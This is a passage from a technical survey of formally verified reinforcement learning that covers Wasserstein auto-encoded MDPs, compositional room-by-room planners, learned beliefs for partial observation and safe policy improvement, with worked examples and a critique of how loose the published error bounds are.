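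Even for a fixed encoder, the model that minimises the KL divergence may not minimise the average total variation. Suppose that 70% of the real states with a given code move to code x and the other 30% move to code y, each deterministically. The KL divergence is smallest if the model predicts x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3, which gives an average total variation of 0.42. Predicting x with certainty would reduce the total variation to 0.30, but the divergence would be infinite because y does occur.

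A model with a smaller loss can be worse for verification. If y is a failure state that follows in 2% of cases, the model with the smaller loss omits it, and a model checker would report that the failure never happens. The KL divergence prevents this because it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to an outcome in the training data.

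## Learning the latent model by optimal transport

A VAE-MDP is trained on a KL divergence, although the guarantees depend on the total variation between real and predicted codes. It also needs annealed weights and special replay buffers to prevent posterior collapse, and its trained transition function has to be replaced by one estimated by counting. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via VAE-MDPs* (2022), a short summary of that work, lists an extension to Wasserstein autoencoders as ongoing. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez presented the extension at ICLR 2023 in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*.

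The new model, the WAE-MDP, produces the same outputs: a discrete latent MDP, the functions φ and ψ, and a distilled policy π̄. Training now minimises an approximation of the transport cost of turning the original policy's behaviour in the real environment into the distilled policy's behaviour in the latent model. This objective directly includes the losses from the error bounds.

### From a transport plan to an autoencoder

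"Behaviour" here means the long-run distribution of single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The original policy generates these transitions in the real environment. In the latent model, a transition starts from a code drawn from the latent stationary distribution. The distilled policy picks an action, the transition function generates the next code, and a decoder turns the result into a real state, action, reward and next state.

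The distance between two transitions is the sum of the distances between their states, actions, rewards and next states. If these are 0.1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2, the transitions are 0.65 apart. The Wasserstein distance between the two systems is the smallest average distance by which transitions must be moved to turn one distribution of transitions into the other.

Searching over all such plans is impractical, but when the decoder is deterministic, a known result about autoencoders allows the search to be limited to plans that pass through the latent space. An encoder maps each real transition to a latent one, and the objective is the average distance between the real transition and its decoded version. The encoder gives a valid plan if the encoded transitions, taken together, have the same distribution as the transitions that the latent model generates. Training cannot enforce this condition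 exactly, so it penalizes the distance between the two distributions with a weight β.

Lemma 3.2 of the paper splits the penalty into two parts. Let E be the distribution of encoded real transitions and M the distribution that the latent model generates. Between them lies a hybrid, H, which takes the code and latent action from a real transition but lets the latent model choose the next code. By the triangle inequality,

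W(E, M) ≤ W(E, H) + W(H, M) ≤ L_P + W(H, M).

E and H differ only in how they produce the next code, so the distance between them is at most the average transition error, L_P. H and M use the same transition function and differ only in where the codes and latent actions come from.

### The objective, term by term

Write s̄ and s̄′ for the codes of s and s′, ā for the latent action and G for the state decoder. The WAE-MDP minimises

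E[ d(s, G(s̄)) + d(a, ψ(s̄, ā)) + d(s′, G(s̄′)) ] + L_R + β · (L_P + W(H, M)),

where all averages are over transitions of the original policy.

| Term | Compares | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| State reconstruction | Real states with decoded codes | Keeps different states apart |
| Action reconstruction | Recorded actions with decoded latent actions | Trains ψ and the action encoder |
| Reward loss, L_R | Real rewards with latent rewards | Trains the latent rewards |
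| Transition regulariser, L_P | Real next codes with predicted ones | Trains the latent transitions |
| Steady-state regulariser, W(H, M) | Codes and actions under the original policy with those of the latent model | Trains the distilled policy |

If the original actions are discrete, the latent model keeps them and the action reconstruction term disappears. The reward loss and the transition regulariser have the same form as the local losses in the value bounds. A VAE-MDP only approximates these local losses, by reconstructing rewards and minimising the rate.

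A drawback of minimising L_P directly is that a model can sometimes lower its total variation by leaving out a rare failure. The KL divergence in a VAE-MDP strongly discourages this omission. The encoder can avoid the problem by giving the states that lead to the failure their own code, if enough codes are available. The problem also does not arise if every state with the same code has the same small chance of failure, because the correct prediction then has zero loss.

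### How the steady-state regulariser distils the policy

The distilled policy π̄ appears in only one term of the objective, the steady-state regulariser. Without that term, every other term could be small while π̄ kept its random initial weights. Only the original network could then choose actions for the latent model, with the action encoder translating its choices. This would require running the real environment alongside the latent model, which rules out model checking.

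Suppose one CartPole code accounts for 20% of the visited states, and the original policy pushes right in 90% of them. This code then appears with "left" 2% of the time in the hybrid H. If π̄ pushes right with probability 0.5, the latent model generates the same pair 10% of the time. A test function that equals 1 for this pair and 0 otherwise shows that the distributions are at least 0.08 apart. Raising π̄'s probability of pushing right to 0.9 removes this difference.

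This comparison matches averages over a code, so it can miss errors in individual situations. Suppose a code covers two equally common situations, a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right. The original policy always pushes left in one and right in the other. The distilled policy matches this average by pushing each way with probability ½ in both, so it pushes the wrong way half the time. The original policy never made these mistakes, so the recorded transitions do not show their consequences. Both regularisers could therefore be zero even though the distilled policy lets the pole fall.

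State reconstruction discourages this outcome because no single decoded state can be close to both leans. But it does not rule the outcome out, because a finite set of codes cannot represent a continuous space without some reconstruction error.

Theorem 3.3 covers the case in which a latent policy ψ generates the transitions in the real environment. The objective then consists of the state reconstruction error, the steady-state regulariser and the two local losses under ψ. There is no action reconstruction term because ψ produced the recorded actions. In this case the objective matches the guarantees exactly, so reducing it reduces the quantities that appear in the bounds.

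Distillation does not meet this condition, because its training data come from the original policy. Even for a well-trained WAE-MDP, L_R and L_P must therefore be measured again with the distilled policy choosing the actions. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez conclude from the theorem that a WAE-MDP could also learn latent models for reinforcement learning in general, not only for distillation.

### The training loop

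Two additional networks, known as critics, estimate the two regularisers. They rely on the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, in which a 1-Lipschitz test function looks for the largest difference between two averages. For each transition in a batch, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Sample a transition (s, a, r, s′) of the original policy.
2. Encode it as s̄, ā and s̄′.
3. Let the latent model draw its own next code, s̄*, from s̄ and ā.
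4. Sample a separate transition from the latent model alone: a code z from the latent stationary distribution, an action from π̄ and a next code from the transition function.

The steady-state critic compares (s̄, ā, s̄*) with the separate transition from step 4. The transition critic compares the real next code s̄′ with the prediction s̄*. The algorithm updates both critics to increase the differences they measure. After a set number of critic updates, it updates the encoders, the decoders, the latent model and π̄ to reduce the full objective.

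The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, because otherwise scaling up its outputs could make the estimated distance arbitrarily large. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz if its gradient has a norm of at most 1 everywhere, so the training adds a penalty equal to the weighted squared deviation of the gradient's norm from 1, evaluated at random points between the samples. For example, a norm of 1.4 gives a penalty of 0.16 times the weight. The penalty encourages the critic to be 1-Lipschitz but does not guarantee it.

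The transition critic also receives the real state and action, so it can apply a different test to each state-action pair. The statistical estimate from 2021 can give even a perfect latent model a positive loss, because a run provides only one next state from each distribution. But for any fixed critic, the sampled differences average to zero when the prediction is perfect, so training targets L_P itself.

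The critic underestimates the distance if it fails to find the best test function, so its result is still not a guarantee. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez therefore evaluate the finished model with the 2021 estimate, which is not too low on average.

The algorithm approximates the stationary distribution required in step 4 rather than computing it from the latent chain. It trains a distribution for the label bits and sets each remaining bit to 0 or 1 with probability ½. The resulting distribution is exactly stationary if both regularisers reach zero, because it then matches the distribution of the real states' codes, which stays the same after one more step.

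The equal probabilities also counteract posterior collapse. CartPole has seven learned bits, so the samples spread evenly over 128 codes for each combination of labels. If φ gave every safe state the same code, that code would make up all of the encoded safe states but only 1/128 of the safe samples. The distance between the two distributions would be about 0.99, and reducing it would strongly push φ to use more codes. A VAE-MDP needed a separate entropy bonus to counteract collapse.

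### Why independent bits cannot represent a simple chain

The relaxation of discrete choices is largely the same as before, with temperatures that fall during training, but the state encoder no longer adds noise. It calculates a number for each bit and sets the bit to 1 if the number is positive and to 0 otherwise. During training, a smooth approximation replaces this step.

The transition function needed a bigger change. In a VAE-MDP, it predicted each bit of the next code separately. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* shows why this fails with a chain of four states. Each state has a three-bit code, where the first bit marks a goal and the second marks an unsafe state. From the starting state, 000, the chain moves to 100 with probability ½ and to 010 and 011 with probability ¼ each.

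The first bit is therefore 1 with probability ½, the second with probability ½ and the third with probability ¼. A model with independent bits that learns these three numbers perfectly multiplies them to get the probability of a code. For 100 this gives ½ · ½ · ¾ = 3/16. The full prediction is:

| Next code | True probability | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (goal) | 8/16 | 3/16 |
| 010 (unsafe) | 4/16 | 3/16 |
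| 011 (unsafe) | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| 000 (the starting state itself) | 0 | 3/16 |
| 001, 101, 110 and 111 (no such state) | 0 | 6/16 |

The model gives 9/16 of the probability to codes that can never come next, so its total variation error is 9/16. Model checking would therefore compute a probability of ¼ for reaching the goal in one step without an unsafe label, when the true probability is ½. The model also gives a probability of ¼ to codes that are both a goal and unsafe.

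More training would not help, because the three bit probabilities are already correct. Other probabilities can reduce the total variation, but only to about 0.41. The best choice sets the first bit to 1 with probability 0.71, the second with probability 0.29 and the third with probability 0, so the model gives the unsafe state 011 probability 0.

The solution is to predict the bits in order and let each one depend on those before it:

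P(b₁, b₂, b₃) = P(b₁) · P(b₂ | b₁) · P(b₃ | b₁, b₂).

In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability ½. If it is 1, both of the other bits are 0. If it is 0, the second bit is always 1, and the third is 1 with probability ½. Multiplying these probabilities gives exactly the true probability of each code. Any distribution over codes can be decomposed this way, so the only remaining limits are the network's capacity and how well it is trained.

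WAE-MDPs implement this with a masked autoencoder for distribution estimation (MADE), an ordinary network in which a mask removes some connections so that the output for each bit depends only on earlier bits. One pass gives all the conditional probabilities for a known code, but to sample a new code, the model has to generate the bits one at a time.

The bits must also remain differentiable during training. WAE-MDPs use the relaxed bits of the VAE-MDP, but the network now calculates each bit's logit from the preceding relaxed bits. This method adapts a masked autoregressive flow, a type of model that transforms independent noise into dependent variables one at a time. At zero temperature the bits are exactly 0 or 1, and a model checker can use the transition probabilities directly.

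### Comparison with VAE-MDPs

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez tested WAE-MDPs on the same five environments as before, again with five random seeds per environment and 30 episodes to estimate returns. The abstract of *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* reports that distillation is up to 10 times faster than with VAE-MDPs.

In every environment, the returns of the WAE-MDP policies approached those of the original policies early in training, whereas VAE-MDPs sometimes needed the whole training budget. The models that the researchers selected for verification had trained for between 120,000 steps in CartPole and 430,000 in Acrobot, while the 2021 curves cover a million steps. The measures against posterior collapse probably explain part of the difference, because slow annealing delays the final objective for much of a VAE-MDP's training.

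The loss curves cover two versions of each model, one with the trained transition function and one with transition frequencies counted after training. For VAE-MDPs, the losses converged slowly and erratically, and the counted frequencies gave better results than the trained function. The better results from counting are consistent with the four-state example, since counting does not assume that bits are independent. For WAE-MDPs, the losses of both versions quickly settled at similar values, so WAE-MDPs do not need the counting step. Skipping it also avoids the problem of state-action pairs that occur only once in the data.

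The improvement in accuracy is less clear. When both methods produced policies with comparable returns, the loss bounds of WAE-MDPs were close to or better than those of VAE-MDPs. In the models selected for verification, the estimated transition loss ranged from 0.13 in LunarLander to 0.65 in Acrobot, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 for most VAE-MDPs. Even with a loss of 0.13, the reachability bound is about 13 at γ = 0.99 and falls below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.88. The WAE-MDP made distillation faster and the trained dynamics usable, but the bounds remained uninformative at the discount factors that long episodes require.

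### When distillation fails

The 2023 paper repeats the earlier claim that a failed distillation can reveal a lack of robustness in the original policy. Delgrange and colleagues had shown no experiment to support that claim. The paper adds that policies that are highly sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, are laborious to distil, but that the result is still formally verifiable. The researchers give no figures for these attempts, and their published curves cover only the five environments listed above.

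There is a good argument for their interpretation. The distilled policy receives only codes, so it is a coarser version of the original. If the original depends on tiny differences between states, the codes remove information it needs. A policy that tolerates small errors in its observations and actions should still work after distillation.

But the size of the latent space determines how much blurring occurs. Suppose a policy keeps a pole upright even when its angle sensor is wrong by half a degree, which is robust enough for many purposes. If one code covers every lean from 2 degrees left to 2 degrees right, the copy receives the same input for leans in either direction, so it may push the wrong way and drop the pole. The failure shows only that the original policy cannot tolerate an error of several degrees, and the application may not need it to.

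The design of the latent spaces makes this explanation plausible. Delgrange and colleagues kept these spaces small for model checking. They acknowledged that a finer partition lets the agent make more precise decisions and that discretizing a continuous space generally loses precision. For a robot with 17 state variables, even their longest code, 16 bits, would be less than one bit per variable. They used at most five latent actions, so the copy could choose among at most five combinations of motor forces for any given code.

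However, small latent spaces do not always cause failure. The WAE-MDP for LunarLander used 14 bits and three latent actions, fewer than the 16 bits and five actions of the 2021 model, and its policy still recovered the original return. How much detail a policy needs depends on the task, so we cannot tell from the number of bits alone which explanation is right.

Two experiments could help distinguish the possible causes of a failed distillation. The first adds noise to the original policy's observations and actions and measures how quickly its return falls. The second repeats the distillation with more bits and more latent actions. If the original policy withstands realistic noise and the finer distillation succeeds, the latent space was too coarse. If a little noise sharply reduces the original policy's return, the policy is fragile, even if a sufficiently fine latent space can reproduce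 it. If results vary widely between random seeds, the cause may be the training, which now includes two critics that must adapt as the model changes.

A successful distillation does not prove that the original policy is robust either. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez point out that the distilled copy can be less fragile than the original, because it acts similarly in states with similar behaviour, which the original may not do. The copy may therefore perform well where the original reacts erratically to small changes.

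Later work avoids the problem by training policies on the latent model from the start. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, by Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, does this for the separate rooms of a larger environment. There is then no original network to imitate, and the policy never has access to details that the latent space leaves out. A latent space that is too coarse would still limit the policy's performance.

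## Composing verified policies in large environments

A single latent model does not scale to a large environment. In nine rooms of 20 × 20 cells, one agent and 11 moving adversaries have more than 10^42 combinations of positions, and a latent chain that preserves enough of this detail quickly becomes too dense to check. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), Delgrange and colleagues instead train and model policies for single rooms, then use the results to compute a route through the whole environment.

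### A map with a room at every vertex

The user supplies the upper level, a graph called the map. Each vertex stands for a room, an MDP with unknown dynamics that the agent can only simulate. In the paper's running example, a robot delivers a package in a warehouse, where listing the doors between halls is easy but modelling how forklifts and workers move is infeasible.

Besides its states, actions and transitions, a room has

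- a set of exit states for each direction, with no state belonging to two exits
- an entrance distribution for each direction, which gives the probability of each starting state when the agent arrives from there, including the positions of any obstacles
- a set of bad states, such as collisions.

The controller has two levels as well. Each room has one low-level policy per exit, whose objective is to reach that exit without entering a bad state (a constrained reachability property). Whenever the agent enters a room, a planner chooses an exit, and the policy for that exit acts until the agent leaves. The overall goal is to reach a target vertex on the map.

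The best exit can depend on where the agent came from. In one example, the policy for the right-hand exit leads to a bad state from one entrance but works from another. The planner therefore has to store the previous room. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, for given low-level policies, a planner that uses only the current and previous rooms can be optimal.

### Training on codes from the start

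In the earlier work, distillation followed the training of an original network. The new algorithm, WAE-DQN, trains the policy on latent codes directly. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent encodes the current state with φ and usually takes the action with the highest estimated long-term reward for that code. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. The algorithm stores the resulting transition.
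2. It updates φ and the latent model on stored transitions, using the WAE-MDP objective with its transition loss.
3. It updates φ and the reward estimates, using the DQN objective. This compares the estimate for a code with the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next code.

Because φ keeps changing, both sides of the comparison in the third step would shift at once. The algorithm therefore calculates the estimate for the next code with slowly updated copies of φ and the value network, which stabilizes training.

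The latent policy generates its own training data, though some stored transitions come from random actions or older versions of the policy. This largely avoids the problem of a distilled copy entering states its teacher never visited, but the user still has to measure the losses with the final policy.

### One number for each way through a room

Value iteration on the latent model gives the discounted value of safely reaching each exit of a room from each entrance. The planner works with a small MDP built from these values. Each state of this MDP records the current room and the previous one. When the planner chooses an exit, the MDP moves to the next room with probability equal to the discounted value for that exit. With the remaining probability, it moves to a failure state and stays there.

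Discounted values can serve as probabilities here because discounts multiply. If the agent leaves one room after three steps and the next after another three, multiplying the two discounts of γ³ gives γ⁶, the correct discount for the whole path. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with the true room values, a controller has exactly the same value in the small MDP as in the full environment. For a 7 × 7 arrangement with doors between all neighbouring rooms, the small MDP needs only 169 states, however large the rooms are.

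Each choice in this MDP leads either to one particular next room or to failure. A fixed plan therefore follows a single route, and its value is the product of the room values along the way. The best plan is the route with the largest product.

The discount also affects which route the planner chooses. Suppose every room takes 40 steps and γ is 0.99. A route through two rooms, each with success probability 0.80, succeeds with probability 0.64. A route through four rooms, each with success probability 0.95, succeeds with probability 0.81. However, their discounted values are 0.29 and 0.16, so the planner chooses the riskier route because it is shorter. An operator who cares mainly about safety needs a discount factor closer to 1, which makes the error bounds larger.

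### The guarantee at the start of an episode

The basic loss bound, γL_P/(1 − γ), limits the average error over all the states the policy visits, but a planner needs a bound on the error at the entrance of a room. Delgrange and colleagues obtain one by using a reset state, which the system enters at the end of every episode before drawing the next starting state.

Let ξ(reset) be the share of time spent in this state. Its inverse is the average length of an episode. Bounding the error in a single state again means dividing the average bound by this share, and the values in the reset state are γ times the average values at the start. This gives

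|V − V̄| ≤ L_P / (ξ(reset) · (1 − γ)),

where V and V̄ are the real and latent values from the start.

The bound still requires a very small loss and many samples. If episodes last 50 steps on average and γ is 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires an L_P of at most 0.00002. By the paper's sample-size formula, estimating this bound to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 4.6 billion steps, even if the measured loss is close to zero. The required number of samples also depends on the estimates, so sampling stops when a condition is met, but Hoeffding's inequality assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

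The derivation also has a gap because it assumes that the reset state leads to another attempt, while the planner's model treats a reset as a failure. The reset state then has value 0 in both systems, so comparing its values gives no information about the start.

A direct count of errors closes this gap and gives a better bound. If every episode decides the task, only the transition errors within one episode matter. Their expected total is the average error per step times the average length of an episode, so

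|V − V̄| ≤ L_P / ξ(reset).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears, and the bound holds even for undiscounted probabilities. With 50-step episodes, a loss of 0.002 guarantees an error of at most 0.1. This target is still demanding, but it is 100 times looser than the one above.

### How errors add up along a route

A route's value is the product of its rooms' values, which are between 0 and 1, so its error is at most the sum of their errors. If each of five room values is within 0.02 of the truth, the route's value is within 0.1. If the same holds for every route, the planner's choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. The planner will tend to choose routes whose values are overestimated, so the values it predicts are likely to be too high.

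This sum requires each room's error under the conditions in which the controller enters it. Training happens in one room at a time, from a starting distribution that the user chooses. In the full environment, the agent's starting state in a room depends on which door it came through and where the obstacles are. A loss measured in training may therefore average over the wrong states.

Theorem 5 of the paper addresses this mismatch:

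|V − V̄| ≤ (L_I + K · L_rooms) / (ξ(reset) · (1 − γ)).

L_rooms is the average of the training losses, weighted by how often the controller uses each room and exit. L_I, the entrance loss, is the average total variation distance between the real distribution of codes at an entrance and the latent model's distribution. The reset probability now refers to the whole task, so its inverse is the average length of a complete run through many rooms.

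The theorem requires the training episodes to cover every state of a room that the composed controller visits in the long run. For example, if an adversary always starts in the middle of the room during training and can never reach the door, the losses contain no information about an adversary waiting at the door.

Coverage alone does not make K small. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, defines K as the largest ratio between the probabilities of a starting state in training and in the full environment, raised to the power of the number of states. If one starting state is twice as likely in the full environment and there are 100 states, this factor is 2^100, about 10^30. The proof also allows a smaller factor, the largest ratio between the shares of time spent in any one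 state in the two settings, but estimating that ratio for every state of a large room is impractical.

To learn the latent entrance distribution, they ran the low-level policies in the full environment with randomly chosen exits and trained a single autoregressive network for all the rooms on 25,600 samples. The theory assumes that the entrance distribution depends only on the door. In the experiments, however, adversaries move between rooms and the agent keeps any damage, so earlier events also affect the next room. A distribution for each door can represent these effects only on average.

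### Four policies for many rooms

Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies, one each for leaving a room to the left, to the right, upwards and downwards. Training a separate policy for each of the four exits in all nine rooms would have required 36. They trained each policy in all nine rooms, starting every episode in a random one.

This reuse is clearly justified if the rooms are exact copies of each other, because they then have the same transition probabilities and one latent model describes them all. Only the entrance distributions can differ. The theory covers this case by letting several vertices of the map refer to the same room.

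When rooms are similar but not identical, the measured loss is an average across them, so it can be low even if the model is inaccurate in one room. If the transition loss is 0.9 in one of nine equally common rooms and 0.01 in the others, the average is about 0.11, but every route through the first room depends on a model that is highly inaccurate there. The guarantee also does not cover new rooms until someone measures the losses in them.

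### Experiments in a grid world and in Doom

The first test environment was a grid world with rooms of 20 × 20 cells. Some adversaries follow the walls, some chase the agent and others move at random. The agent loses a life when it touches an adversary or runs out of time, and it can collect power-ups that make it temporarily invulnerable. The second environment was a map with eight rooms in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent sees a single image of the game and its own velocity, angle and health. Adversaries pursue and attack the agent, and a new one appears about every 60 steps.

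For comparison, Delgrange and colleagues trained a single DQN policy for the whole grid world with nine rooms and 11 adversaries. It received an extra reward for getting closer to the target, three lives instead of one, and a time limit five times as long as for the single rooms. The policy learned to touch fewer adversaries but struggled to reach the target. WAE-DQN learned to leave single rooms safely.

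They then measured the transition losses of the four latent policies in each environment, with a precision of 0.01 and a confidence level of 95%:

| Exit | Grid world | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Left | 0.778 | 0.449 |
| Up | 0.496 | 0.379 |
| Down | 0.481 | 0.481 |

Finally, Delgrange and colleagues computed planners for the original environments and for harder versions, without retraining the policies or latent models. The next table compares the value that the latent model predicts with the results of 30 runs, all for γ = 0.99:

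| Environment | Lives | Adversaries | Observed success | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
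| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The controller succeeds in about half of the runs with 25 rooms, which is good evidence that the policies transfer to a larger map. In the largest environment it almost always fails, even with seven lives.

The predictions are accurate in Doom, where they differ from the observed discounted values by less than 0.02. They are poor in the grid world, where the prediction is 43 times the observed value with nine rooms and three lives, and 760 times the observed value with 49 rooms. The latent model predicts a discounted value, so the observed discounted value is the only fair comparison. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid predictions consistent with the observations because the predictions lie between the observed discounted value and the observed success rate.

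Increasing the number of lives from one to three raised the success rate in nine rooms but lowered the observed discounted value from 0.075 to 0.010. This is hard to explain, because extra lives should add successful runs without slowing down the ones that would have succeeded anyway. The planner may have chosen a slower route, or the policies may act differently when the agent has more lives. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

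### The bound applied to the measured losses

The most favourable case is Doom with eight adversaries. Dividing the observed discounted value by the success rate gives 0.262, or 0.99^133. Successful runs therefore averaged at least 133 steps, and the average over all runs was at least 119. The smallest loss measured in Doom is 0.320. Even if the entrance loss were zero and K had its smallest possible value of 1, Theorem 5 would give an error bound of about 3,800 for a value that cannot exceed 1.

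The direct count reduces this bound to 38, which is still too large to be useful. The bound would fall below 1 only for runs of about three steps. Delgrange and colleagues do not report the entrance loss or K, and both can only make the bound larger.

The loss estimate is too high when the environment is random, so some of the measured loss may come from random adversaries rather than errors in the model. This could explain why the Doom predictions are accurate despite such large losses. Their accuracy is then an experimental finding about these runs and does not follow from the theorems. For three of the four exits, the losses are lower in Doom than in the grid world, which is consistent with the better predictions in Doom, but two environments are too few to establish that the loss predicts accuracy.

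### What the user supplies

Training one policy for the whole task requires only a simulator and a reward. The two-level method needs a map, the exit states of every room, labels for bad states, and a simulator that can start an episode at suitable entrances. The user also has to judge which rooms are similar enough to share a policy. In return, each policy solves a short task with frequent successes, and if the target on the map changes, only the plan has to be recomputed.

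The comparison with DQN does not separate the effect of the map from that of the latent models. DQN received the distance to the target but had to learn the route between rooms. A more informative baseline would combine the same planner with ordinary DQN policies for single rooms.

Such a planner could also estimate its values by testing. A 3 × 3 map with doors between all neighbours has 68 combinations of entrance and exit. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 9,900 independent episodes for each combination, or about 670,000 short episodes in total, would put all 68 values within 0.02 of the truth with 95% confidence. If the entrance distributions depend only on the door, the error for a route through five rooms is then at most 0.1, with the same confidence. The planner therefore does not need the latent models for an informative guarantee, though they remain useful for checking additional properties.

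Other researchers have combined policies without a latent model. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues decompose a task and represent it with a parametric MDP, in which some transition probabilities are variables. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a neural policy for each subtask along with a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function of the state that decreases on average until the agent reaches its target and is large in unsafe states. This function gives a lower bound on the probability of success. They combine the bounds for the subtasks into one for the whole task. According to Delgrange and colleagues, this method requires known transition probabilities and deterministic policies, while theirs needs only a simulator and also allows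 randomized policies.

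## Partial observation, and latent models learned together with the policy

The latent models described so far need the full state of the environment, because φ cannot compute a code without it. Their guarantees also apply only to a fixed policy, so they do not cover training, when WAE-DQN changes the policy and the model together. Later work relaxes each of these assumptions.

### Beliefs in place of states

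In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a) after action a leads to state s′. One observation rarely identifies the state, so the agent has to use its history of actions and observations. A belief b summarizes this history as a probability distribution over the current state. After each step, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / N,

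where N makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a machine is either good or worn, and a good machine wears out with probability 0.05 per step. A good machine is loud 10% of the time and a worn one 60%. If the believed probability that the machine is worn is 0.10, the predicted probability for the next step is 0.10 + 0.90 · 0.05 = 0.145. A loud reading raises it to 0.145 · 0.6 / (0.145 · 0.6 + 0.855 · 0.1) ≈ 0.50, and a second loud reading one step later raises it to 0.87.

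The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards, so a policy needs no other memory. But updating the belief requires knowing the probabilities and summing over all states. Most deep reinforcement learning agents instead compress the history with a recurrent network, which may discard information the policy needs.

### A learned belief update

Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, learn the belief update from a latent model. Their algorithm trains three parts in turn:

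1. A WAE-MDP learns the dynamics. It treats each pair of state and observation as one state, so that a decoder can recover the observation from the code. A normal distribution around the decoded observation then serves as the latent observation function.
2. A belief network receives the current belief, the action and the new observation, and outputs a distribution over codes. Training reduces the KL divergence from this distribution to the exact update in the latent model.
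3. A policy learns from the parameters of the belief. Its training does not change the belief network, so the belief has to represent the hidden state and not just whatever helps the current policy.

The normal distribution in the first part is necessary for learning. Without its spread, a code whose decoded observation differed even slightly from the real one would get probability 0, and the belief network would have nothing to learn from.

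The method requires the true state at every training step, because φ encodes it together with the observation. The deployed agent uses only actions and observations. Avalos and colleagues point out that the state can come from a simulator's memory during training, or from extra sensors on a robot in a laboratory. The method is unsuitable if nobody can measure a hidden quantity, such as a driver's intentions, even during training.

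### Why the value bound stays large

The main theorem bounds the average difference between the real value V(h) and the latent value V̄(h) over the histories h that the policy produces:

E |V(h) − V̄(h)| ≤ [L_R + B_R + R̄_max · L_B + γ · K_V · (L_P + B_P + L_B + L_O)] / (1 − γ).

L_R and L_P are the local losses. L_O is the total variation between real and latent observations, and L_B is the distance between the network's belief and the exact latent belief. B_R and B_P measure how much the rewards and transitions differ between the true code and a code drawn from the belief. K_V is R̄_max / (1 − γ), where R̄_max is the largest absolute latent reward.

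Avalos and colleagues explain that the latent model reproduces the environment when all the losses reach zero. However, B_P can be large even if the model and the belief are both exact. In the machine example, after one loud reading, a state drawn from the belief differs from the true state with probability 0.5. The total variation distance between the next-state distributions of a sound and a worn machine is 0.95, so this moment contributes 0.475 to B_P. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −½ and ½, the bound multiplies this by 4,950, although values cannot differ by more than 100. The bound can be small only if the history almost determines the parts of the hidden state that affect rewards and transitions.

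L_O causes a similar problem when the observation is an exact reading of a continuous quantity. A normal distribution gives probability 0 to any single value, so the total variation is 1 however narrow it is. The theorem shows which errors matter, but it does not give an operator a usable error estimate in either case.

A second theorem concerns whether the belief is a good input for the policy, meaning that histories with similar beliefs should have similar values. Its error term divides the losses by the probability of each history. If each observation had four equally likely outcomes, a particular sequence of 20 would have a probability below one in a trillion, so the losses would be multiplied by more than a trillion.

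### Results without model checking

Avalos and colleagues compared their algorithm with a recurrent agent and with DVRL, an earlier method that also learns beliefs, training five instances of each. In one task, the agent sees one card at a time and must name the suit of the card from eight steps earlier. Only the new algorithm learned to remember that far back. In CartPole with hidden velocities, the recurrent agent learned faster, but the new algorithm eventually matched it. The new algorithm earned the highest rewards in a version of Space Invaders that hides the aliens' direction and does not distinguish friendly from enemy fire. With noisy observations, it found good policies quickly, while the recurrent agent reached a similar level later and less consistently.

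These results show that the learned beliefs are useful for control. They do not isolate the benefit of the latent model, because neither of the other methods uses the true states during training.

Avalos and colleagues did no model checking in these experiments and leave verifiable policies to future work. Even if the latent model has finitely many codes, the belief is a vector of real numbers, like the memory of a recurrent policy, so there is no finite Markov chain to check. Rounding the beliefs, as Carr and colleagues did with a network's memory, might work, but it would add another approximation whose error would have to be bounded.

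### How a good model misleads after a policy change

The second assumption is that the policy stays fixed, but learned models are often used to improve the policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong.

First, the new policy may enter states the old one rarely visited. In their example, the old policy almost never takes an action that leads to a region with negative rewards. The latent model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, but this error barely affects the average losses. A planner that relies on the model will choose this action.

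Second, a code may be adequate for the old policy but not for the new one. Suppose an agent reaches state x with probability 0.9 and state y with probability 0.1, and φ gives both the same code. The usual action has the same value in both states, so merging them does no harm. Another action earns 2 in x but −20 in y. If the old policy tries this action 1% of the time, the agent sees the gain in nine episodes out of 1,000 and the loss in one. An agent that reacts to the gains and always takes this action earns 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 20 = −0.2 on average, worse than before. The better policy takes it only in x, but the agent cannot do so until φ gives the two states different codes.

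### Small updates and the improvement theorem

Delgrange and colleagues address both problems by limiting how much each update can change the policy. For a constant C between 1 and 2, the new policy must satisfy

2 − C ≤ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ≤ C

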